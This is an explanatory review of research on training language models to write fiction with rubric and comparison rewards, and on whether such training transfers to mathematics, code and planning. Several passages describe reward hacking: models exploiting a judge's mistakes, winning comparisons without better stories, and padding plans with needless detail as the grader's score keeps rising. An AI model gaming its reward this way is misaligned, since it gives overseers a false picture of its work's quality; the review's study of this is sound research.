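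Gunjal, Wang and colleagues developed a training method called Rubrics as Rewards for medical and scientific questions. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against the whole rubric, and that score is the reward. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tried the same approach on short fiction with Qwen3-4B, a small model that already followed instructions. The score rose steadily to near the maximum. But when GPT-5.2 compared stories from before and after training, the trained model's win rate fluctuated and stopped improving within a few hundred steps. Its stories repeated phrases more often, and some contained stray symbols or foreign words, including one with a string of symbols in the middle of its first sentence.

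Motwani and colleagues also trained models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. The stories kept getting better on that criterion, but their overall quality improved for about 100 steps and then declined.

This pattern was already familiar in 2023, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model to represent what people want and trained others to imitate it. When they optimised a language model for an imitation's score, that score kept rising, while the original's score rose at first and then fell. This kind of reward hacking is usually called over-optimisation. An imperfect score can be useful for a while, so the result depends heavily on when researchers stop training or how they change the score.

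### Better at choosing than at writing

If no stronger judge is available, a model might still learn from its own opinion. Many people can tell which of two stories is better without being able to write either. The generation-verification gap measures how far this is true of a language model. The model writes several drafts for a prompt and picks the one it thinks best. Then, averaged over many prompts,

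gap = quality of the chosen draft − average quality of a single draft

Suppose four drafts have qualities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.45. Choosing the best one gains 0.15 over the mean, while choosing at random gains nothing on average.

With only two drafts, Motwani and colleagues show that the gap splits into two parts:

gap = average difference in quality × (chance of choosing the better draft − 1/2)

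The chance here gives more weight to pairs that differ more. If two drafts differ by 0.2 on average and the model picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is (0.7 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.04. This is because the better draft is 0.1 above the pair's average and the worse one is 0.1 below it, so the model gains 0.1 in 70% of cases and loses 0.1 in the other 30%.

They also prove that a small, idealised training step that rewards the drafts the model prefers raises average quality in proportion to this gap. The result explains how training can fail. If all the drafts become equally good, the first part is zero. If the judge can't tell them apart, the second part is zero. If training has led the model to exploit the judge's mistakes, the judge may choose the worse draft more than half the time. The gap is then negative, and further training makes the stories worse.

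A judge doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful for training. If it picks the better draft 68% of the time, it still favors better drafts on average, and its random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But if it also consistently prefers longer stories, that bias will remain, and training will make the stories longer.

To test whether the gap exists for fiction, Motwani and colleagues had two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each compare all its own drafts for a prompt and select the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 then judged the selected drafts against single drafts. The selected drafts won more than half the time, even when chosen from only two. Their advantage grew with the number of drafts and was greater for the larger model at every number.

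This test used GPT-5.2's judgments to define quality, so it shows only that a small model can pick out the drafts a larger model prefers. If both models have learned to favor the same ornate prose, they will agree whether or not readers like it, so the best evidence has to come from people.

### Adding one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues propose Rubric Curriculum RL, a method that tries to use this gap without letting the model exploit it for long. The model writes eight drafts for each prompt. A fixed copy of the model from before training then compares every pair of drafts on one criterion at a time. A draft's score on each criterion is the share of the other seven drafts that it beats.

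Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asked. Every 100 steps, the researchers add another, until there are 13. Plot and character come early, dialogue and pacing come later, and originality comes last. The newest criterion always counts for half the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half equally:

reward = 1/2 × win rate on the newest criterion + 1/2 × average win rate on the earlier criteria

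Suppose three criteria are in force, and a draft wins 5 of its 7 comparisons on the newest, 3 of 7 on the second and 6 of 7 on the first. Its reward is

0.5 × 5/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 6/7 = 0.68

Each comparison has one winner, so the average reward of the eight drafts is always 0.5, and this draft's advantage is 0.68 − 0.5 = +0.18. On a fixed scale, all eight drafts might eventually score 0.95, and the model would have nothing left to learn from. With comparisons, they can't all score high, because a draft can do well only by beating the others.

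Asking about one criterion at a time also gives clearer feedback. When a judge chooses between two stories on 13 qualities at once, a more original story may lose because its dialogue is worse, and the verdict doesn't show which quality decided it. Motwani and colleagues calculate that, for closely matched stories, a single verdict based on K equally weighted criteria carries only about 1/K² as much information about any one of them as a verdict on that criterion alone. For 13 criteria, this is 1/169. However, separate verdicts require 13 times as many comparisons. Eight drafts make 28 pairs, so each prompt needs 364 comparisons instead of 28.

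The researchers change the emphasis every 100 steps to prevent over-optimisation, because a single criterion stopped helping after about that many steps. They keep the earlier criteria in the reward so that the model doesn't get worse on them.

The training used only 200 prompts, which the model had written beforehand after analysing existing short stories. No story could be longer than 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words.

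### What the training achieved

Three professionals with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories, without knowing which model wrote each story. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and their kappa was 0.55. The trained model also won on each of six narrower questions, from 61.5% for coherence to 66.5% for creativity. The annotators didn't favour longer stories, so length doesn't explain the trained model's wins.

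This is good evidence that a model can improve its short fiction using only its own judgement and a list of criteria written by people. But the annotators compared the trained model only with its starting point, so we can't tell from their verdict which part of the method was responsible. Motwani and colleagues used model judges to test that. The table shows results for scoring drafts one at a time or comparing them in pairs, and for using the whole rubric from the start or adding criteria gradually. Win rates are against the untrained model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

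| Training of Qwen3-4B | Win rate on FictionBench (%) | Win rate on Creative Writing Bench (%) | Score on the LechMazur benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77.0 |
| Whole rubric, single scores | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| Gradual criteria, single scores | 55.7 | 61.4 | 79.6 |
| Whole rubric, pairs | 69.6 | 68.2 | 82.0 |
| Gradual criteria, pairs | 73.9 | 69.3 | 80.9 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing pairs. Adding criteria gradually raised the win rates by another 4.3 and 1.1 points but lowered the third score. It had a much larger advantage in the second benchmark's Elo ratings, 1,577 to 1,195. Three runs with the criteria in random orders had win rates of 74% to 81% on FictionBench, so the planned order from basic to advanced skills didn't help. On Creative Writing Bench, the same runs won 51%, 62% and 72%, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

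The judges also disagreed about how much the model had improved. Creative Writing Bench scores each story against a rubric and also compares stories directly. The average rubric score rose from 45.4 to 50.1 with GPT-5.2 as judge and from 51.2 to 58.1 with DeepSeek V3.2. With Claude Opus 4.5 it fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0, although Claude still chose the trained model's story in 59% of direct comparisons. A judge may detect a small improvement only when the two stories are side by side, or the trained model may have learned something that wins comparisons without making its stories better.

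Larger models gained more from training. The trained model's win rate against its untrained version was 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion, which fits the finding that larger models have a larger gap. Training didn't make up for size, though. The 4-billion-parameter model won only 2% of its comparisons with the untrained 14-billion-parameter model before training and 28% after.

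Motwani and colleagues also applied the method to answers to health questions. There, gradually adding criteria worked almost as well with single scores (a 13.4% improvement) as with pairs (14.6%). They suggest that a judge can easily score criteria such as whether an answer lists all of a treatment's side effects. A judge can't score plot reliably, but it can often pick the better of two plots.

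### A rubric for every request

General criteria such as "pacing" fit some stories better than others. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a separate rubric for each request. The model proposes 15 to 20 qualities the piece might need, merges them into 5 to 8, and then describes what each level of performance would look like. A judge model scores the finished text, and the reward is the total score divided by the maximum possible. For example, scores of 7, 8, 6, 9 and 5 out of 10 on five qualities would give a reward of 35/50, or 0.7.

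The writer sees the judge's rubric before it starts, which makes training more efficient but also makes any gap in the rubric matter more. Zhao and colleagues point out that the writer gets no direct reward for meeting a requirement the rubric leaves out, and that a requirement listed twice under different names counts double.

They trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rubrics and example texts and assigned the scores. On WritingBench, a collection of 1,000 writing tasks, the smaller model's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 and the larger one's from 0.713 to 0.871. Four human experts gave lower scores but found similar improvements, from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one.

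Reinforcement learning accounts for only about a quarter of the smaller model's gain. Imitating the best of five example texts, with the rubric attached, had already raised its score to 0.816. In the tests, a small model also gave Writer-R1 a rubric for each request, and such rubrics improved models without Writer-R1's training too. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.796 when it answered directly and 0.864 when it used the rubrics to revise its answers. Part of Writer-R1's lead over other models may therefore come from having better instructions.

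WritingBench mostly tests practical writing, such as business, legal and academic documents. One of its six areas is literature and art, where the smaller model's score rose from 0.64 to 0.84. Zhao and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence about reports than about fiction, where a story can meet every stated requirement and still be dull.

### Learning from screenwriters

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, also used human judgements, but from professionals rather than vote counts. Screenwriters compared over 4,000 pairs of story continuations. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain which continuation was better, and kept about 1,400 explanations whose verdict matched the screenwriter's and stayed the same when the order of the stories changed. They trained a Qwen model to imitate these explanations, then used reinforcement learning to train it on the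 remaining pairs and on other pairs where several AI models agreed. The model received +1 for choosing the right story and −1 for choosing the wrong one.

The finished judge agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A preference model that was trained from the same Qwen model but gave only a number agreed on 54.1%.

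This conflicts with LitBench, where a model that gave only a number did best and written reasoning lowered agreement. Data may explain part of the difference, because LitBench had about ten times as many human comparisons. Its reasoning judges also learned only by imitating explanations, while reinforcement learning added 5.2 points to Li and colleagues' judge. Reddit readers may also reward a joke that a model can recognise without analysis, while a screenwriter checks whether a scene follows the outline and suits the characters. Finally, a preference model at 54.1% is close to guessing, so it is a weak baseline.

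Li and colleagues then used their judge to train a 72-billion-parameter writing model. For each request, they picked one of the model's drafts at random and gave every other draft +1 if the judge preferred it to that one and −1 if not. This takes fewer comparisons than matching every pair, but the scores depend on which draft they pick. If it is the worst one, all the others earn the same reward.

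On 300 new requests, people preferred the trained writing model to its starting version in 72.4% of comparisons and preferred the starting version in 17.5%, with the rest tied. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trained model won 59.1% and lost 25.4%. It also won 62.7% of comparisons with a version trained the same way but with the weaker preference model as its reward. So a preference model that is right only about two times in three can still be a useful reward for training, and a more accurate one seems to produce better writing.

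### From stories to novels

All of these results come from very short texts. The stories in LitBench average 550 words, Motwani and colleagues' are no longer than about 800, and Li and colleagues' target excerpts are at most 2,000 characters. A novel is more than a hundred times as long as any of these. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose 450-word excerpts partly because they thought the models of the time couldn't sustain plot and quality over thousands of words without help. They argue that a good excerpt is a building block for a good book, since people also write novels piece by piece. But liking an excerpt doesn't show that a reader would want to finish the book.

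Consistency is the part of a long story that a judge can check most objectively. A character shouldn't have brown eyes in one chapter and green in another. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduces a test called ConStory-Bench that measures such mistakes by their density:

error density = 10,000 × number of errors / number of words

A story of 8,000 words with six contradictions has a density of 7.5 per 10,000 words. Most models made many errors on this test, and GPT-5 with reasoning did best. Models generally did worse when they invented a story from scratch than when they continued, expanded or completed an existing one.

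Longer stories give a model more chances to contradict itself, but the number of contradictions per word doesn't always rise. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that even strong models lose consistency in long stories, yet some had fewer contradictions per word at 12,000 words than at 3,000. The paper still treats length as a general risk, since a few early mistakes can look less serious when the model adds several thousand words without any.

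The judge also becomes unreliable at the length of a novel. According to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), when a judge model reads a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it reports grows much more slowly than the story does, because it can't list them all. If it finds 20 in a story of 10,000 words and 40 in one of 100,000, the measured density falls from 20 to 4 per 10,000 words, even if the longer story is just as inconsistent. A model rewarded for low density could raise its score just by writing more.

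To make stories of different lengths comparable, the paper has the judge list errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, checking each against everything that came before. Used as a reward, this score would leave errors in most of the book uncounted unless the judge repeated the process for each part. Even then it would measure only consistency, so a boring novel could score well.

Scoring whole novels would also take a lot of computing. Comparing two 100,000-word drafts means reading 200,000 words. Rubric Curriculum RL makes 28 such comparisons for each criterion, so with all 13 criteria the judge would have to read about 73 million words to score eight drafts of one novel. Motwani and colleagues suggest running a tournament instead of comparing every pair, but that would save little with only eight drafts. Each draft would still get only a single number for the whole book, which wouldn't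 show which chapters were good.

For long tasks such as research, Motwani and colleagues propose judging the work in stages, though they haven't tested this. The model would first learn to find good sources, then to combine them, then to write the report, with criteria for each stage. A novel could similarly be divided into an outline and chapters. Judges would compare shorter texts, and each reward would apply to a particular piece of writing. But some of what makes a novel good isn't visible in a single chapter. A clue in chapter 3 may look like a pointless detail until chapter 30, so a judge who has read only the opening might prefer the draft that leaves it out.

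## Can novels train general capability?

A language model can learn from a novel without anyone scoring the whole book, which would take a lot of work. A base model learns by predicting each word of existing text, and the text supplies the right answer, so every published novel can serve as training material. Learning by writing new stories still requires a judge, and the studies of fiction described so far measured only whether the writing improved, not whether other abilities did.

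### One word at a time

A base model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the probability p to the token that the author actually used, its error, or loss, is

loss = −ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a sentence in a novel begins "She locked the door and put the key in her", and the next word is "pocket". A model that gave "pocket" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the author wrote "mouth" instead, and the model gave that word a probability of 0.01, the loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.61, more than six times as large. Training then makes the actual word slightly more probable in that context.

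A 100,000-word novel contains roughly 130,000 tokens, so a model trained to predict each token gets about 130,000 scores from it. Basic reinforcement learning would give the model one score for writing a whole novel. Token prediction also needs no reader, opponent or simulator, and it works equally well on a cookbook or a court judgment.

### Understanding or imitation?

Grammar and common phrasing are enough to predict many words, but not all of them. A detective novel might end with "The murderer is", followed by a name. With five suspects, a model that can't follow the clues might give each name a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. A model that has worked out the answer might give the right name 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. To predict such words well across many novels, a model would need to keep track of what people know and want, how they plan, and what tends to cause what. Knowledge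 of chemistry, law or arithmetic helps predict other kinds of text, and no single trick works for all of them.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it. In a murder mystery, the novelist decided who the murderer was, while the model has to infer it from the clues. Learning to predict what people write therefore doesn't obviously limit a model to their level of ability.

However, the incentive to solve the murder is very small. Naming the murderer correctly lowers the total loss on the novel by 1.5. Matching the author's style slightly better, enough to lower the average loss by 0.01 per token, lowers the total by 1,300. At first, a model therefore reduces its loss much more by learning spelling, grammar and style. Once it has learned most of these, a larger share of its remaining errors will be ones that only understanding can fix, and it will make many of them across a big collection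 of text. GPT-3's abilities persuaded even Ngo that training on prediction can achieve more than he had expected. But a model can also name the murderer because its training data included a review that gives away the ending.

A more basic objection is that prediction rewards imitation, whatever the quality of the text. If a character makes a mistake in arithmetic, the model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake. If the first half of a novel is clumsy, the best prediction is that the second half will be clumsy too. A base model that can distinguish good writing from bad can therefore still produce bad writing. Reinforcement learning can help by favouring the model's better outputs.

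None of these arguments is specific to novels. DeepSeek's base model was trained on both e-books and web pages, so we can't tell from its abilities what the books contributed. To isolate the effect of novels, researchers would have to train two models from scratch on the same amount of text, one with novels and one with other prose in their place, and test both on tasks unrelated to fiction. The replacements should be as long as the novels. A clue and its explanation may be 80,000 words apart in a novel, so replacing novels with short articles would also remove most of the model's practice with long texts. A third model could be trained on the same novels with their chapters in random order. If it did as well as the model trained on the chapters in the right order, the novels' long-range structure probably contributed little.

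### Plans for the author's next chapter

Predicting text can also supply a reward for reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) describes a model that reads notes on a story, reasons about them, and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. The reward depends on how much the plan helps a second model predict the chapter the author actually wrote, so it needs no reader or judge model.

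The second model is a copy of the first from before training, and it never changes. It calculates its perplexity on the author's chapter, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. The plan's score is

improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without the plan)

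The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for one from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and 1 for 2% or more. If a plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5% and the reward is 0.9. The gain at each token is small, but the gains multiply, so over a chapter of 2,000 tokens the plan makes the author's exact text more than ten trillion times as probable.

Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in or after 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen. They used 22 for training, four for checks during development, and four for testing. For each exercise, the model received an outline of the whole book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter, and a short synopsis of the next chapter. The books supplied 1,347 usable chapters, or about 45 each. A book therefore provides far fewer exercises than in ordinary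 next-word prediction, but each exercise requires a plan for a whole chapter.

Before training, the plans of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made the novelists' chapters very slightly harder to predict. After training, its plans improved prediction on the test books by 0.6% (historical fiction) to 1.7% (science fiction). The untrained copy of the model then wrote chapters from the plans, and people who worked in creative writing compared them with chapters from other methods.

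From these comparisons, Gurung and Lapata estimate that readers would prefer a chapter based on a trained plan to one written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to one based on an untrained model's plan 64.7% of the time. Each estimate rests on about 20 comparisons. If readers had no preference, they would still choose the trained plan's chapter at least 13 times in 20 about 13% of the time, so the second result could easily be luck. The advantage over writing without a plan was large for creativity and language but almost absent for plot and characters. This is odd for a method that trains planning, though the model had the same synopsis in both cases. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the real author's chapter to a model's.

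The reward treats the author's chapter as the only right answer. Suppose a woman in the book sells her late father's house, and the model plans a chapter in which she burns it down. The model's chapter might be better, but its plan makes the author's text harder to predict, so it gets no reward. Giving the model a synopsis with a rough outline of events reduces this problem, but then the model gets little practice at inventing a plot. A plan might also be rewarded for guessing the author's vocabulary. Over 60 comparisons, the correlation between the improvement score and readers' preferences was 0.33, so the score is only a weak measure of quality.

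Gurung and Lapata judged the plans only by the chapters they led to, so their experiment can't show whether the model got better at planning anything else. They suggest using the same kind of reward for long summaries and question answering. It might work better still for texts that report facts. A model could read the method of a scientific experiment, reason about it, and be rewarded for making the published result more probable. Because the result depends on how the world works, an answer that differed from it would usually be wrong.

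A cruder reward from existing text counts the word sequences that a model's reply shares with a reference reply. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares this reward with a preference model's score. On a test in which models write 96 story chapters and GPT-4.1 scores them, a Llama base model scored 30 out of 100. A version that another group had trained to match reference replies scored 45, and a version trained with the preference model scored 49. For a Qwen base model, the three scores were 39, 43 and 54. The two groups used different training data, so the type of reward may not explain the whole difference.

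### Practice at conversation, tests in mathematics

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether training with a judged reward helps in mathematics. They trained models to reason at length before replying to about 7,500 requests that people had made to a chatbot, using the preference model's score as the reward. For comparison, they trained other copies to reply without separate reasoning. Most of the models had first been trained to imitate about 6,000 replies from Google's Gemini.

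In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained for a further 120 steps on conversation, on mathematics problems, or on an equal mixture of the two. The table gives results on the MATH-500 competition problems and on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's replies to those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Training after imitation | Mathematics, direct reply (%) | Mathematics, reasoning first (%) | Conversation, direct reply (%) | Conversation, reasoning first (%) |
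|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 18.8 | 26.8 | 29.7 |
| Conversation | 18.8 | 19.4 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Equal mixture | 21.4 | 24.0 | 36.6 | 39.0 |
| Mathematics | 21.5 | 24.7 | 25.3 | 28.5 |

Training on conversation raised the mathematics score of the model that replied directly by 5.8 points, about two-thirds of the gain from training on mathematics. The model that reasoned first gained only 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500. One explanation is that both models learned to write longer replies, by nearly 170 words on average. A longer reply gives the direct model room to work through a problem, which the other model already had in its reasoning. If so, the direct model mainly learned to show its working and learned little about mathematics.

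The requests may also have included some mathematics, since people ask chatbots about all kinds of things. Training on mathematics slightly lowered the conversation scores, so the benefit was not mutual.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran the same conversation training on four models, each with and without reasoning. In all eight cases, this training raised the MATH-500 score from its level after imitation. But for the two models that already followed instructions, most of the gain recovered points lost during imitation. The Qwen version scored 74.6% before imitating Gemini. Imitation reduced this to 54.0% without reasoning and 62.6% with it, and conversation training then raised the scores to 65.8% and 65.0%. Only the Llama version without reasoning ended above its original score, by 5.4 points.

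Other abilities got worse. Scores on zebra puzzles fell in six of the eight cases, by up to 2.5 points. Scores on a test of following simple, exact instructions, such as avoiding commas, fell in seven. Bhaskar and colleagues say the second drop happened because the preference model can't reliably detect whether a reply followed such an instruction.

The choice of preference model also affects other abilities. With a newer and generally stronger preference model, the Llama model that reasoned before answering improved more at conversation than it did with the original, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 61.1% to 47.7%. With the original, this score stayed at about 61%.

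The paper also reports that a Qwen model that another group had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics scored 53 on the test of story chapters, almost the same as the version that Bhaskar and colleagues trained directly on conversation. The untrained base model scored 39, perhaps partly because it often failed to produce a proper reply, which either kind of training could fix. *R2-Write* (2026) compares models that reason before answering with versions that don't, and finds that reasoning improves scores much less on writing tests than in mathematics.

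### Training on creative writing alone

In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing fiction. They trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions on mathematics, coding, general questions or creative writing. The writing data contained 6,650 conversations. For creative writing, a judge model compared pairs of attempts, and the reward depended on whether it marked each attempt as better, worse or tied. They then tested every copy in all four areas.

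| Training | Mathematics (%) | General questions (%) | Coding (%) | Creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 41.5 | 29.6 | 74.2 |
| Creative writing | 56.0 | 42.0 | 30.1 | 78.3 |
| Mathematics | 56.9 | 37.9 | 29.9 | 74.2 |
| Coding | 55.1 | 40.1 | 36.1 | 71.6 |
| General questions | 55.1 | 51.3 | 30.5 | 63.0 |

Creative writing was the only one of the four subjects that didn't lower the average in any other area. Li and colleagues measure such effects with

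transfer from A to B = ln(score on B after training on A) − ln(score on B before)

This is ln(63.0/74.2) = −0.16 from general questions to creative writing, a substantial loss. It is ln(56.0/55.5) = +0.01 from creative writing to mathematics, almost no change.

The gains of half a point from creative writing are probably too small to mean anything. In mathematics, the average includes a fall from 18.0% to 15.3% on the 2024 AIME and a rise from 57.5% to 61.0% on AMC-23, which has only 40 problems. A second table in the paper lists the writing-trained model's mathematics score as 55.6% instead of 56.0%, a difference almost as large as the gain. It is still useful to know that practice at creative writing, with another model's evaluation as the reward, did little or no harm to mathematics, knowledge or coding.

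Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, had a larger effect than the training itself. When Li and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.1 during training on creative writing, the model's final score in mathematics was 57.8%, higher than after training on mathematics at the usual temperature. Its scores rose to 44.9% on general questions and 82.5% in creative writing, but its coding score fell to 27.4%, below the untrained model's.

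Their explanation involves entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. They found that training on creative writing raised entropy in every area, while training on mathematics or coding lowered it. An equation usually has fewer valid continuations than a story, so a model that picks unusual words more often may make more mistakes in mathematics. Lowering the temperature could have prevented these mistakes. On this account, some of the apparent transfer between subjects is only a change in how random the model's answers are.

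Li and colleagues got their best results by training one model on all four subjects in the order coding, mathematics, general questions and creative writing. It scored 60.4% in mathematics and 84.2% in creative writing, compared with 54.8% and 83.0% for a model trained on a random mixture. It also beat the model trained only on creative writing by 5.9 points in that subject. Lowering the temperature had already provided 4.2 of those points without training on any other subject, so the gain is weak evidence that mathematics and coding teach something useful for writing.

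### One method in several fields

A training method can work in two fields without any ability carrying over between them. Motwani and colleagues improved both short fiction and answers to health questions by adding criteria gradually, but this doesn't show that practising stories improves medical advice. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) describes a reward for associative thinking that improved storytelling the most and code generation the least, and made one model worse at code. The gains in code would count as transfer from storytelling only if the training included no coding problems.

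Better evidence comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, who trained separate models on different subjects and tested each on the others. The task was to write a plan for a research project. A language model read thousands of published papers and extracted a research goal from each, along with ten things that a good plan must include. The model in training saw only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A copy from before training then checked the plan against the ten items and a list of seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and justifying each choice. An item counted only if that part of the plan broke none of the guidelines:

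reward = items satisfied / 10 − 1 if the plan breaks the format rules

A plan that satisfies seven rubric items earns 0.7, but an equally good 800-word plan earns 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. This model has to infer what a good plan needs because, unlike Writer-R1, it isn't given the rubric before it writes.

After training on machine-learning goals, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote plans that experts preferred 70% of the time to the ones it wrote before. The experts found the new plans more thorough but less feasible, preferring them on feasibility in only 36% of comparisons. Training also transferred between fields. A model trained only on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals and by 17.5% on goals from recent preprints in eight quantitative subjects. On the preprint goals, it improved more than a model trained on goals from preprints.

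An ability learned in medicine evidently carried over to other sciences, but the task was always to write a research plan. The grading also used the same seven guidelines in every subject, so a model that learned to add detail and justify its choices would score higher in all of them. The comparisons between subjects relied on three AI judges, whose majority verdict on machine-learning plans agreed only modestly with the experts' (kappa of about 0.30). Goel and colleagues leave open whether training with rubrics improves other kinds of planning, such as planning a holiday.

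The researchers also saw the over-optimisation that affects fiction. After about 120 steps, scores from the model's own grader kept rising but no longer matched those from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The plans had begun to fill with unnecessary details, so the researchers used the version from step 100.

In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), training only on judged science questions led to lower scores than training only on mathematics, even in science. The science-trained model scored 77.7% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 83.1% for the mathematics-trained model. The scores were 63.7% and 68.6% on a coding test, and 60.9% and 61.3% on graduate-level science questions. These are final scores, so they show which subject did better but not how much either one improved the model. Science questions also tend to have right answers, so they are an imperfect guide to how training on fiction would work.

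### An experiment on fiction alone

None of these studies trained a model only on stories and then tested it on planning and unfamiliar tasks as well as mathematics and code. Two studies of other subjects show how this could be done. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. When allowed many attempts at each problem, the model solved more hard mathematics problems than before, although neither stage included mathematics. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares a model trained on games with models trained on mathematics and on code by giving them all the same reasoning problems.

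An experiment on fiction could start with copies of one model and train each copy for the same number of steps:

| What the copy trains on | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward for winning comparisons | The total effect of practice at fiction |
| The same story requests, with winners picked at random | How much comes from longer answers, better formatting or less random output |
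| Letters and reports, judged in the same way | Whether stories teach more than other judged writing |
| Mathematics problems with known answers | How large a gain this model can make |
| Published stories, by next-word prediction | Whether writing stories teaches more than reading them |

The experiment needs the copy with random winners because even random rewards can improve Qwen models' mathematics. Without that copy, a gain after training on stories wouldn't show that the model learned anything from them. For the same reason, the experiment should include models from at least two families.

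Every copy would then take tests in mathematics, code and planning, and play unfamiliar games. A program should do the scoring wherever possible, because a judge model might give higher scores to a copy that had practised writing just for its more polished prose. For planning, the program could check whether an itinerary stays within a budget and reaches each museum during opening hours. Human readers would also have to confirm that the copy trained on stories had become a better writer. Otherwise, the experiment couldn't show whether learning to write well helps with other tasks.

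The tests would also have to be large. If two copies each get about half of n problems right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

standard error = √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 500 problems, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, so a true gain of half a point would be too small to detect. For half a point to be twice the standard error, each copy would need about 80,000 problems. Giving all the copies the same problems would reduce this number, as would allowing several attempts at each. The researchers should also repeat the training with different random seeds and test at more than one temperature.

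The length of the stories could matter too. Writing an 800-word story gives a model little practice at the consistency and long-range planning that a novel requires, so a negative result with short stories wouldn't rule out a benefit from training on novels. Researchers could test this by training another copy on stories of many chapters, with rewards for keeping earlier promises to the reader, and checking whether it improved more on long planning problems than the copy trained on short stories.
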